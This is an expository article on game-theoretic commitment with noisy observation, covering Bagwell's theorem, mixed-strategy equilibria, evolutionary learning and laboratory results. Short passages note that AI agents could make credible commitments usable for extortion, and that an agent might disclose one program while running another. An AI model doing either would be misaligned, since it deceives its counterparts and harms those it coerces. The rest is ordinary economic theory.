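# Commitment and cooperation when commitments are observed imperfectly

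## What it means to commit and to be observed

In game theory, a commitment is a choice of action, rule or program that its maker can no longer change when others respond. A firm that has built an oversized factory, a government that has ratified a treaty and a trader who has handed all decisions to a fixed program have each given up some freedom to act later. This can benefit them, because competitors and partners then have to adjust to something fixed. But others can adjust only to what they know about, and they usually learn of a commitment through a source that can be wrong, such as a market rumour, an inspector's report or a partial look at someone else's code.

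Standard models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and argued that even slight noise in what the second player sees removes the first mover's advantage. Other economists soon disputed this claim. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already raised the practical worry, remarking that communication between bargainers is often "neither entirely impossible nor entirely reliable".

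### Games, best responses and equilibrium

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define a game by its players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff function, which gives every player a number for each combination of actions. Players prefer outcomes with higher numbers. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. If everybody moves once and at the same time, a strategy is just an action. In 1928, John von Neumann reduced games with many successive moves to this simpler form by having the players choose their whole plans simultaneously, as Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*.

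A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing alone. The outcome need not be good for anyone. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's number first.

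| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is the best response either way, and the same is true for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would give each player 5 instead of 1. In this version of the game, a player who defects on a cooperator gains only one point, while the other loses five. Those proportions determine how accurate a signal has to be for cooperation to hold.

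A pure strategy is one action chosen with certainty. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with set probabilities, and players value it by its average payoff. Randomizing does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against someone who cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns 5x on average and defecting earns 6x + (1 − x) = 5x + 1, so defecting earns one point more whatever x is.

Other games have an equilibrium only if players randomize. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors and a thief can try one of them. If the guard always watches the left door, the thief takes the right one, and the guard would then want to switch. If the guard watches the left door 60 percent of the time, the thief still prefers the right. In the only equilibrium, each picks a door with probability one half, and both are then indifferent between the doors. In general, a player who randomizes in equilibrium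 must find all the actions they might take equally good, since otherwise they would do better to drop the worse ones. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize, which is called using mixed strategies.

### Moving first

A commitment turns a simultaneous game into one with a leader, who commits, and a follower, who responds after receiving some information about the commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game of this type in a laboratory experiment. The game models a market in which two firms decide how much to produce. Each player chooses between two actions, S and C, and the leader's payoff is again listed first.

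| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both players choose at the same moment, C earns the leader more than S whatever the follower does (6.40 instead of 4.80 if the follower plays S, and 3.20 instead of 1.60 if the follower plays C). The follower's best response to C is C, so both play C and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can do better by playing S. The follower then earns 2.40 from S but only 0.80 from C, so the follower plays S and the leader gets 4.80. This is the Stackelberg outcome, which the leader can secure when the follower observes the commitment perfectly. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described the leader's advantage in a market of two firms in 1934.

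The leader gains from playing S only because the follower changes its reply. The leader would earn more by playing C against any fixed action by the follower.

### Schelling's two requirements

A commitment can bring that kind of gain only if it is irreversible and its maker communicates it reliably to the other side. Huck and Müller credit both conditions to Schelling.

A pharmacy safe with a time lock is a simple example of a commitment that others can observe. Robbers want to be in and out quickly, and staff under threat would normally open the safe at once. CVS Health (2022), an American pharmacy chain, has fitted its stores with safes that open only after a delay. Employees cannot override the delay, which makes the commitment irreversible. The stores also display signs announcing the safes, and these are just as necessary. A robber who does not know about the delay will threaten the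 employees anyway, leaving them worse off than if they could comply. The company reported a 50 percent fall in robberies in the places that got the safes after a first trial in Indianapolis, but this figure cannot separate the effect of the locks from that of the signs, or either from other changes in the same years. Schelling gave similar examples in 1956, citing time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver did not control the lock.

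Either requirement can fail on its own. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to buy it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price is any higher. Buying at any price above $16,000 would now leave the buyer worse off than walking away, by $2,000 if the price is $17,000. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. But the seller might also offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and if that works, the commitment was never irreversible.

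Communication can fail because a commitment binds its maker before the other party hears of it. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each bound on signing but unable to tell the other until the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they hold incompatible final positions and there is no sale.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. Whether a commitment is credible is therefore a separate question from whether it is real. For example, a pharmacy with an ordinary safe can deter robbers with a convincing sign saying that the safe has a time-delay lock, until somebody finds out that it doesn't. The paper suggests that AI agents could be used to make credible commitments, and warns that the same ability could be used for extortion.

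Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action and so amounts to moving first, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. A threat is one kind of conditional commitment, a commitment to act in a way that depends on what its maker learns about the other side. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a player would need a conditional commitment. If she commits to cooperating no matter what, the other player has a reason to defect, which leaves her with 0 and the other with 6. Her promise is useful only if it takes the form "I cooperate if you do", and to keep it, she needs some way of telling whether the other player cooperates.

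### Signals and their errors

A signal is the information a player receives about another player's commitment. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the signal differs from what the other player chose.

Huck and Müller produced such errors by hand. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope, and drew a chip from an urn of 100 numbered chips. The experimenters wrote a signal on the outside and sealed the envelope for the follower, who had to respond before opening it. One chip produced the wrong signal in one version (ε = 0.01), and ten did in another (ε = 0.1).

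Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of error are seldom equally likely. People often cannot see whether an agreement has been kept, so they rely on something they can measure. In Schelling's example, an employer who cannot watch every clerk may treat stock losses above a certain limit as evidence of theft. An honest clerk will sometimes exceed the limit through breakage or miscounting, and a careful thief may stay below it. Describing both errors takes two numbers. The false-alarm rate p is the probability of a bad signal when the counterpart has kept the commitment, and the detection rate q is the probability of a bad signal when the counterpart has not. A perfect signal has p = 0 and q = 1. If p and q are equal, a bad signal is equally likely either way and carries no information. The urn with ten bad chips, which makes both errors equally likely, has p = 0.1 and q = 0.9.

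What a bad signal should lead its recipient to believe depends on p and q, and also on what the recipient believed beforehand. Suppose that one counterpart in ten breaks a pledge, and that p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. Out of 100 counterparts, 90 keep the pledge and 9 of those set off a false alarm. Ten break it, and the signal catches 9. There are 18 bad signals in all, and half of them point at people who did nothing wrong. A signal with a 90 percent detection rate thus raises the probability of a breach from 10 percent to only 50 percent. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. With b for the probability of a breach before the signal arrives,

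probability of a breach, given a bad signal = qb / (qb + p(1 − b)).

The probability of a breach after a bad signal is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. Of the 82 people with a good signal, 81 kept the pledge and 1 broke it, so the probability of a breach after a good signal drops to about 1.2 percent.

Under the rule, a recipient who is certain from the start that nobody breaks the pledge (b = 0) stays certain after a bad signal, as long as false alarms can happen. The game itself determines the starting belief. In equilibrium, b must equal the probability that the counterpart's strategy produces a breach, and that probability depends on how the recipient will react to signals.

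### Three things to be wrong about

In the envelope experiment, the signal was about an action the leader had already taken. The leader wrote S or C on the sticker before the follower chose, and the follower's response could not change it, so the follower had one fixed fact to infer. The same is true when the signal is about a rival's factory or a trading partner's conduct last month.

A signal may instead concern the rule or program that will choose the action. Block and Levine study players who each adopt a code of conduct and cannot depart from it. Each player then privately receives a signal, 0 or 1, where 0 suggests that both have adopted the same code and 1 that their codes differ. A code specifies an action for each signal, such as cooperating after a 0 and defecting after a 1. The signal 1 appears with probability p when the codes are the same and with probability q when they differ.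 Block and Levine's examples are a poker player whose face gives away a bluff and an interrogator who can tell that a suspect is lying. Duclaux and colleagues extend the idea to software code, the weights of an AI model, company bylaws and constitutions, including programs that read one another's code before acting. In practice, full access is rare. An outsider may be able to question a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it.

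Rules are harder to observe than actions, because different rules can produce the same behaviour. Someone who always cooperates and someone who cooperates only after a good signal look identical until a bad signal comes.

A player may also disclose one program and run another, so even a reader who fully understands the disclosed code may not know what the machine is running. In the pharmacy, the corresponding doubt is whether the safe behind the counter is the model described on the sign. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this gap for zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that something has a certain property without revealing the thing itself. Such a proof can establish that some code is safe, but not that the agent on the other end of the conversation is running it. Attestation addresses this with a cryptographic statement, rooted in hardware, of which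 code a machine has loaded. However, a verifier who does not know what that code does learns little from the attestation.

An action is fixed before the signal about it arrives, but a rule can respond to signals it receives, so errors on both sides can affect what both players do. Better information about a rule doesn't help if the player is running a different one. Detecting this requires evidence about what the machine is running, which a closer reading of the code can't provide.

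## Why slight noise can remove the first mover's advantage

In Huck and Müller's market game, the leader earns 4.80 if the follower sees the commitment perfectly and 3.20 if both players choose at the same time. Bagwell proved that, in pure strategies, even a slightly unreliable signal can remove the whole advantage of moving first. In the market game, with any error rate above zero, the only pure equilibrium gives the leader 3.20.

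### The theorem and its proof

Bagwell compared the simultaneous version of a game with finitely many actions to a noisy-leader version, in which the follower sees only a signal of the leader's action, and the signal can be wrong. He proved that the two versions have the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes if every signal can occur after every action and the follower has exactly one best response to each of the leader's actions.

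To see why, take a pure equilibrium of the noisy-leader game, and let *a* be the leader's action in it.

1. In equilibrium, the follower is responding to a leader who plays *a* with certainty.
2. Every signal can occur after *a*, so the follower stays certain of *a* and puts any contrary signal down to error.
3. The follower therefore plays its one best response to *a*, which we can call *b*, after every signal.
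4. The leader now faces the reply *b* whatever it does, and will keep to *a* only if *a* is its best action against *b*.

So *a* and *b* are best responses to each other, and therefore an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The converse also holds. If *a* and *b* are an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, a follower who plays *b* after every signal responds optimally to *a*, and the leader can do no better than *a* against *b*.

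A leader who has chosen S still cannot reverse that choice. But the leader has lost the reason to choose S, because the follower's reply no longer depends on what the leader chooses.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) explain the same point through the signal's value in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. They consider a follower who may or may not receive the signal, and a leader who does not know whether it arrived. In a pure equilibrium, the follower chooses the same action and earns the same payoff whether or not the signal arrives, so the signal is worth nothing to the follower.

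### The market game with errors

The follower in the noisy market game sees one of two signals, s or c, which matches the leader's action with probability 1 − ε. A plan sets an action for each signal, so the follower has four possible plans: always play S, always play C, follow the signal (S after s, C after c), or do the reverse. The table gives the average payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Always S | Follow the signal | Reverse the signal | Always C |
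|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 4.80 − 3.20ε, 2.40 − 1.60ε | 1.60 + 3.20ε, 0.80 + 1.60ε | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20 + 3.20ε, 4.80 − 1.60ε | 6.40 − 3.20ε, 3.20 + 1.60ε | 3.20, 4.80 |

Suppose that ε is 0.01, the leader plays S and the follower follows the signal. The leader earns 4.768 and would get only 3.232 from C, so it has no reason to change. But the follower earns 2.384 and could earn 2.40 by always playing S, because a follower who knows that the leader has chosen S also knows that any c signal is an error. Once the follower always plays S, the leader can raise its payoff from 4.80 to 6.40 by switching to C. The follower then does best by always playing C, after which neither player can gain by changing. The leader ends up with about 1.57 less than it earned at the start, although the follower stood to gain only 0.016 by ignoring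 the signal.

If the leader plays S, the follower does strictly best by playing S whatever the signal, and if the leader plays C, by playing C whatever the signal. These are the only two candidates for a pure equilibrium, and the leader would abandon the one with S, so only the one with C remains. Turocy (2016) ran the same check by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, using Bagwell's example, where the leader gets 5 from a perfectly observed commitment and 4 from simultaneous play. With a signal that was right 99 percent of the time, the only pure equilibrium was the simultaneous one.

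The follower earns 4.80 when the signal is noisy and only 2.40 when it is perfect. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that the follower in such a market suffers because the leader knows that the follower knows the leader's output, not from the knowledge itself.

### Why the result jumps at ε = 0

Every payoff in the table changes smoothly with ε, but the pure equilibrium with commitment exists only at ε = 0. If the leader plays S and the signal is perfect, the follower never sees c, so following the signal and always playing S both earn the follower 2.40. The follower can therefore plan to play C after c without lowering its own payoff, and this threat gives the leader a reason to play S. When ε is above zero, the follower sometimes sees c and has to carry out the threat against a leader who did play S, so ignoring the signal earns more than following it.

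The follower gains only 1.60ε by ignoring the signal, but any gain, however small, rules out a Nash equilibrium. If players passed up very small gains, commitment would survive very small errors. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, found that both players strictly lose by changing their plans in the equilibrium without commitment, but the follower's loss from switching to its next-best plan approaches zero as the noise does. In the market game, a follower facing C earns 4.80 by ignoring the signal and 4.80 − 1.60ε by following it. These small differences are a reason for caution about using the theorem to predict behaviour, and Huck and Müller's experienced subjects did not behave as it predicts.

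Slight noise also changes the follower's beliefs abruptly. If a follower expects S and a perfect signal shows C, the follower has to drop that expectation, and Bayes' rule gives no answer because it would require dividing zero by zero. If the signal can err even once in a million cases, the follower still expects S after seeing C.

Noise also removes a standard objection to the equilibrium without commitment. Even with perfect observation, it is a Nash equilibrium for the leader to play C and the follower always to play C. Game theorists usually dismiss this equilibrium because it violates subgame perfection, the requirement that players respond sensibly to whatever they have seen. A follower who has seen S would give up 1.60 by playing C. With noise, the follower sees only a signal, so a follower who expects C and receives s can reasonably treat it as an error and play C. Greinecker, Meier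 and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, note that even sequential equilibrium, a stricter version of subgame perfection for games with hidden moves, excludes nothing in Bagwell's model.

### What the proof takes for granted

The restriction to pure strategies attracted the earliest criticism. If the leader randomizes, the follower can learn something from the signal. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed that Bagwell's game has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

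The proof also relies on the follower having only one best response. Suppose we change the market game so that the follower earns 2.40 from either action when the leader plays S. The follower then loses nothing by playing C after a mistaken c, so following the signal is a best response to S at any error rate ε. The leader prefers S as long as 4.80 − 3.20ε is more than 3.20 + 3.20ε, which holds for error rates below one quarter, so commitment survives in a pure equilibrium. This result depends on the tie, however, and the slightest change in the follower's payoffs can break it.

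A third assumption, that any action can produce any signal, excludes many ordinary kinds of imperfect observation, such as those in which information is sometimes missing but never wrong. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's main example, the follower sees the leader's action perfectly with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. The leader gets 7 from a successful commitment and 6 from simultaneous play. If it cheats on a follower who expects the commitment, it gets 10 when the follower sees nothing and 6 when the follower sees the action, or 10 − 4*p* on average. If *p* is at least three quarters, the leader gains nothing by cheating and gets the full 7 in a pure equilibrium. If *p* is two thirds or less, the pure equilibrium is the one without commitment. Between these values, the leader's payoff rises from 6 to 7 in a mixed equilibrium. Missing information therefore weakens commitment gradually,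 and a follower who sees nothing a quarter of the time weakens it less than one whose signal is wrong once in a thousand cases.

Errors may also be limited in size. Someone estimating a factory's capacity from a photograph may be off by ten percent, but not by much more. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies noise of this kind. In Maggi's model, which Greinecker and colleagues build on, two identical firms choose quantities from a continuous range. The follower's signal always falls within a band around the leader's true quantity, so the follower can rule out quantities far from the signal. Even so, Maggi found that in every pure equilibrium the leader produces the Cournot quantity, the amount each firm would produce if both chose at once.

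His argument considers small deviations by the leader. Suppose the follower expects the leader to produce more than the Cournot quantity, and gives the same reply to every signal in a band around the expected quantity. If the leader cuts its output slightly towards the Cournot quantity, nearly all the signals it might generate still fall inside the band, so the follower's reply rarely changes. The leader's gain is roughly proportional to the cut, but the risk of a signal outside the band is much smaller, because signals near the edge are very rare. If their probability density falls to zero linearly, a cut one tenth as large carries one hundredth of the risk. For a small enough cut, the gain therefore exceeds the risk.

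But these pure equilibria can require the follower to respond foolishly to some signals. A signal near the Stackelberg quantity shows that the leader produced close to that amount, and the Cournot quantity may not be a good reply to any output consistent with the signal. Greinecker and colleagues exclude such replies by requiring sequential equilibrium. They prove that the leader's payoff in every sequential equilibrium approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the band narrows, because the leader can always produce the Stackelberg quantity and the follower must then respond to something near it. By Maggi's result, these equilibria cannot be in pure strategies. The effect of noise on commitments that vary in size therefore depends heavily on whether an observer can be wildly wrong or only slightly wrong.

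The follower must also be free to decide how to respond to the signal after receiving it. If it had handed its decision to a program that plays S after s and C after c, it could not ignore an unwelcome c, and the leader would get 4.80 − 3.20ε by committing to S. In the market game, the follower would not want to commit to such a program, because it does better when the leader's commitment fails.

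Finally, the follower has to be certain of what the leader will do. In a pure equilibrium, this certainty comes from knowing the leader's payoffs and trusting the leader to act on them without mistakes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider this the weakest point of the theorem, because people are seldom so sure of someone else's rationality, preferences or beliefs that they would learn nothing from observing that person's action.

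### How much doubt is enough

The market game shows how much uncertainty the follower needs before it will act on the signal. Playing the wrong action lowers its payoff by 1.60 in either case (from 2.40 to 0.80 against S, and from 4.80 to 3.20 against C), so it should play C whenever the first mover is more likely than not to have played C. Let *b* be the probability the follower gives to C before the signal arrives. By Bayes' rule, C is more likely than not after the signal c if *b*(1 − ε) > (1 − *b*)ε, which simplifies to *b* > ε. If the signal is wrong one time in a hundred, the follower will act on an unexpected c as long as it had given C a probability above one percent.

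Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer write that even the slightest uncertainty gives information about the leader some value. This holds for perfect information, but a noisy signal has value only if it can change the follower's decision, as their own result for noisy signals requires. Here, the follower's doubt must exceed the signal's error rate. Maggi and Adolph each identify a source of such doubt that does not depend on the leader randomizing.

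### A leader with private information

In the main version of Maggi's model, the leader knows something about itself that the follower does not, such as its production costs. These costs don't directly affect the follower's profit, which depends only on how much each firm produces. But leaders with different costs choose different quantities, so a follower that knows exactly how much each type of leader would produce may still not know how much this one has produced.

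We can add such types to the market game, where S stands for the leader's larger output. Suppose that two percent of leaders have costs so high that they always choose C, two percent have costs so low that they always choose S, and the rest have the payoffs in the table. Let the error rate ε be 0.01 again. If the ordinary leaders play S, the follower initially gives C a probability of two percent, which is twice the error rate. After the signal c, that probability rises to about 67 percent, so the follower responds with C. Because the follower now acts on the signal, an ordinary leader gets 4.768 from S and 3.232 from C, and therefore plays S. This is a pure equilibrium in which commitment keeps nearly all its value.

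The equilibrium without commitment breaks down for the same reason. If the ordinary leaders played C, a signal of s would probably come from a low-cost leader, and the follower would respond with S. An ordinary leader could then gain by switching to S. This step requires the low-cost leaders because, without them, all leaders could play C, and the follower would be certain of C and ignore the signal.

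Pooling, where several types choose the same action, also limits Maggi's general result. He found that with private information and small noise, every equilibrium outcome is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except for a possible interval of pooling. Private information helps the leader only to the extent that it leads different types to act differently.

### A leader who sometimes slips

Doubt can also arise when everyone's payoffs are known. Adolph (1996), in *Commitment, Trembling Hand Imperfection and Observability in Games*, added trembles to Bagwell's model, so players have a small probability of taking an action they did not intend. For example, a manager orders the large production run and the factory delivers the small one. Two short accounts of her result disagree. Oechssler and Schlag report that trembles restore commitment. Huck and Müller report that if the noise is small relative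 to the trembles, the only pure equilibrium approaches that of the simultaneous game, which would leave commitment worthless.

The market game supports Oechssler and Schlag. Suppose the leader intends S but plays C by mistake two percent of the time, and the signal of the action actually played is wrong one percent of the time. The follower's doubt is again two percent, so it plays C after the signal c. A leader who intends S earns about 4.74 on average, far more than it would get by intending C. If the leader intended C, it would sometimes slip into S, and the follower would also act on the signal s, so the leader would again have a reason to choose S. The leader therefore intends S in the only pure equilibrium, and its payoff approaches 4.80 as slips and signal errors both become rarer, provided slips remain more common than signal errors.

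If the leader slips less often than the signal is wrong, the follower goes back to ignoring the signal, and the leader gets about 3.20. So when the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, a leader who never slips does worse in the pure equilibrium than one who slips 2 percent of the time.

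## Equilibria in mixed strategies that restore the advantage

If the leader plays C by mistake two percent of the time, the follower can't be sure which action the leader took and so has a reason to act on the signal c. A leader who makes no mistakes can create the same kind of doubt by sometimes choosing C deliberately. Bagwell's theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to pure strategies. Bagwell worked out the mixed equilibria of his example, but he based his conclusion on the pure equilibrium.

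In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens objected that game theory had so far offered no justification for considering only pure-strategy equilibria. They showed that, under certain regularity conditions, every game in which the follower observes the leader's action with noise has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome as the noise goes to zero.

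### How randomizing gives the signal its force

In the market game, a follower who sees c should play C if, before the signal, it thought the leader would play C with probability above the error rate ε, and S if that probability was lower. Suppose the leader plays C with probability exactly ε. Then the probability that the leader played S and the signal was wrong, (1 − ε)ε, equals the probability that the leader played C and the signal was right, ε(1 − ε). A follower who sees c therefore considers the two moves equally likely, so it is indifferent between S and C and willing to randomize. After s, the leader has almost certainly played S, so the follower plays S too.

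The leader must be indifferent too. For any given reply, C earns the leader 1.60 more than S. For either action, the reply S earns the leader 3.20 more than the reply C. The leader is therefore indifferent if choosing S instead of C raises the probability of the reply S by exactly one half. Let *x* be the probability that the follower plays S after c. The follower replies with S

- with probability (1 − ε) + ε*x* if the leader plays S, and
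- with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x* if the leader plays C.

The difference is (1 − 2ε)(1 − *x*). Setting it equal to one half gives *x* = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), which is about 49 percent at ε = 0.01 and 37.5 percent at ε = 0.1.

In the mixed equilibrium, which van Damme and Hurkens call the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's payoff is 4.80 − 1.60ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate. The payoff is 4.78 at an error rate of one percent and 4.60 at ten percent, compared with 3.20 in the pure equilibrium. In this game the mixed equilibrium exists for error rates up to one quarter. Above that, the signal is wrong so often that S would not be worthwhile for the leader even if the follower always acted on the signal.

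Huck and Müller call the second mixed equilibrium the noisy Cournot equilibrium. The leader plays S with probability ε, so S and C are equally likely when the follower sees s, rather than when it sees c as in the first mixed equilibrium. The follower always plays C after c, and plays S after s with probability 1/(2 − 4ε). As the noise vanishes, the outcome approaches that of simultaneous play. The table compares the three equilibria at ε = 0.01.

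| Equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after s | Follower plays S after c | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 3.20 | 4.80 |
| Noisy Stackelberg | 99% | always | 49% | 4.78 | 2.41 |
| Noisy Cournot | 1% | 51% | never | 3.22 | 4.76 |

So an outcome close to the Stackelberg one is still possible when the noise is slight. The dispute is about which equilibrium to expect. The players' preferences do not settle this, because the leader prefers the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium and the follower prefers the pure one.

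### The case for each equilibrium

Van Damme and Hurkens built a selection theory, a procedure for picking one equilibrium among several, from elements of earlier theories by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Their theory picks the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. According to Huck and Müller, van Damme and Hurkens also gave several arguments that perfectly rational players would find this equilibrium the obvious one to expect. An argument for the pure equilibrium is that each player would lose by departing from it, whereas in the mixed equilibria both players are indifferent between at least two plans.

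The follower only has to be unsure what the leader chose. This doubt can arise even if no firm leaves its output to chance, which may seem an odd thing for a firm to do and an even odder one for its rival to believe. If 99 leaders in 100 always play S and one always plays C, a follower who meets one of them at random is in the same position as a follower facing a single leader who plays C one percent of the time. When some doubt already exists, leaders only have to randomize enough to supply the rest. If half a percent of leaders have costs so high that they always choose C, and the signal errs one percent of the time, the other leaders need to choose C only about half a percent of the time. Once the share of high-cost leaders exceeds one percent, nobody has to randomize.

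The follower's probabilities are harder to defend. At ε = 0.01, the follower has to play C about 51 percent of the time after seeing c, but it has no reason to, because it earns about 2.41 whatever it does after c. It would earn the same by always playing S without looking at the signal. The 51 percent is needed only to make the leader indifferent between S and C. If the follower plays C less often after c, the leader does better with C. If the follower plays C more often, the leader does better with S every time, so the follower no longer doubts that the leader chose S, and ignoring the signal becomes its best response again.

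This matters less if followers overlook the tiny gain from ignoring the signal when leaders always play S. Leaders then have a clear reason to play S, and nobody has to mix with exact probabilities.

### What happens if players learn

Oechssler and Schlag studied populations of leaders and followers who adjust their behaviour over time, and asked which equilibrium they would reach. Their game has different payoffs from the market game but the same best responses and equilibrium probabilities.

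In evolutionary models, plans that earn more gradually spread through large populations. With noise, the pure equilibrium attracts every population that starts close enough to it, and this region does not shrink to nothing as the noise vanishes. The noisy Cournot equilibrium is unstable. Near the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, behaviour can cycle. When nearly all leaders play S, followers who ignore the signal do slightly better and become more common. Leaders then gain by switching to C, which makes the signal worth heeding, so followers who heed it spread and leaders return to S. In the replicator dynamic, the standard model of this kind, a plan's growth rate is proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average, and the cycles never settle down. If this growth rate is divided by the average payoff, behaviour spirals in to the equilibrium.

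Their next model has a finite population, in which individuals occasionally pick a plan at random. As these random choices become rare, the process spends almost all its time in the pure equilibrium if the population is larger than 1/ε, which is 100 players for an error rate of one percent and ten for an error rate of ten percent. If one leader out of *N* switches to S, the share of leaders playing S is 1/*N*. When this share is below ε, followers still attribute the signal s to error and keep playing C. Oechssler and Schlag could not reach a general conclusion for smaller populations.

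Only the last of Oechssler and Schlag's models favours the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. In it, a small fraction of each population is always switching to the best response to the current mix of plans. As the noise vanishes, nearly every starting point leads to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. But players have to know the exact mix, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic. At ε = 0.01, a follower would have to know whether more or less than one percent of leaders are playing C. A sample of 100 leaders wouldn't be enough to tell, because if the true share is one percent, the sample would contain one such leader on average, but often none or two.

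In the published version of *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler conclude that almost all the processes they studied allow the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage, and that many lead only to it. Learning therefore gives the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium less support than van Damme and Hurkens's selection theory does.

### More players, and a supplier with market power

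The mixed-strategy argument extends to games with many leaders and many followers. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that for generic payoffs, which exclude special cases such as exact ties, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game with perfect observation is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise. If the game with perfect observation has several subgame perfect outcomes, the theorem guarantees this for only one of them, which may not be the one a particular leader wants.

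Additional followers can also restore commitment without any randomizing. Suppose two followers see the same noisy signal and want to match each other's action, whatever the leader has done. They can both play one action after s and the other after c. Neither gains by deviating alone, even if both are certain that the signal is wrong. The leader's choice then affects what they do. Bagwell's proof no longer applies because the followers have more than one equilibrium response to each of the leader's actions.

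Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found a class of games in which no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome under perfect observation, however small the noise. The leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. The supplier makes a profit when the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, but must make zero profit when the leader randomizes.

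Bhaskar (2005) proves in *Games Played in a Contracting Environment* that, when prices are quoted privately, a buyer can randomize between buying and not buying only if the price equals cost. A buyer randomizes only when the two options are equally good, so if the price were above cost, the supplier could cut it slightly and turn a probable sale into a certain one. A buyer who definitely buys can be charged up to the amount they would lose by doing something else.

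In the market game, suppose the leader can play S only with a machine that a single supplier makes at no cost, while C requires no machine. With perfect observation, the leader earns 4.80 from S before paying for the machine and 3.20 from C, so the supplier charges 1.60. Commitment works, but the supplier takes the whole benefit, leaving the leader with 3.20. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium at ε = 0.01, the price is zero and the leader keeps 4.78, more than with perfect observation. The two firms' actions are still close to the Stackelberg outcome, but the division of money between the leader and the supplier changes abruptly. Bhaskar (2005), in *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment*, notes that the approximation does work if suppliers have no monopoly power or if the outcome does not depend on commitment.

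### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested these predictions with students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Of 120 economics undergraduates taking an intermediate course, 40 played the market game with a perfect signal, 40 with an error rate of one percent and 40 with an error rate of ten percent. Half of each group were leaders and half followers, and they kept these roles for five rounds without meeting the same opponent twice. The instructions described the game only as players A and B choosing left or right. Another 22 people later played ten rounds at the ten percent error rate. The table gives the number of leaders who chose S in each round.

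| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal (20 leaders) | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 | | | | | |
| ε = 0.01 (20 leaders) | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 | | | | | |
| ε = 0.1 (20 leaders) | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 | | | | | |
| ε = 0.1, longer session (11 leaders) | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the first round, an error rate of one percent did not significantly change leaders' choices. At ten percent, 7 of 20 leaders chose S, compared with 15 of 20 when the signal was perfect. Huck and Müller take this as some support for Bagwell's prediction among inexperienced players, provided the noise is large enough to notice. With practice, leaders moved towards S in all the noisy sessions. In the last round, 19 of 20 chose it at one percent noise. At ten percent, 14 of 20 chose it in the short session and 9 of 11 in the long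 one.

Followers rarely ignored the signal and played C, as the pure equilibrium requires. After the signal s, they played C in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5 percent. With a perfect signal, followers who had seen the leader play S chose C slightly more often, in 10.4 percent of cases. Even in the first round at ten percent noise, when most leaders chose C, six of the seven followers who received s played S. The inexperienced leaders thus acted as if followers would ignore the signal, when most followers responded to it.

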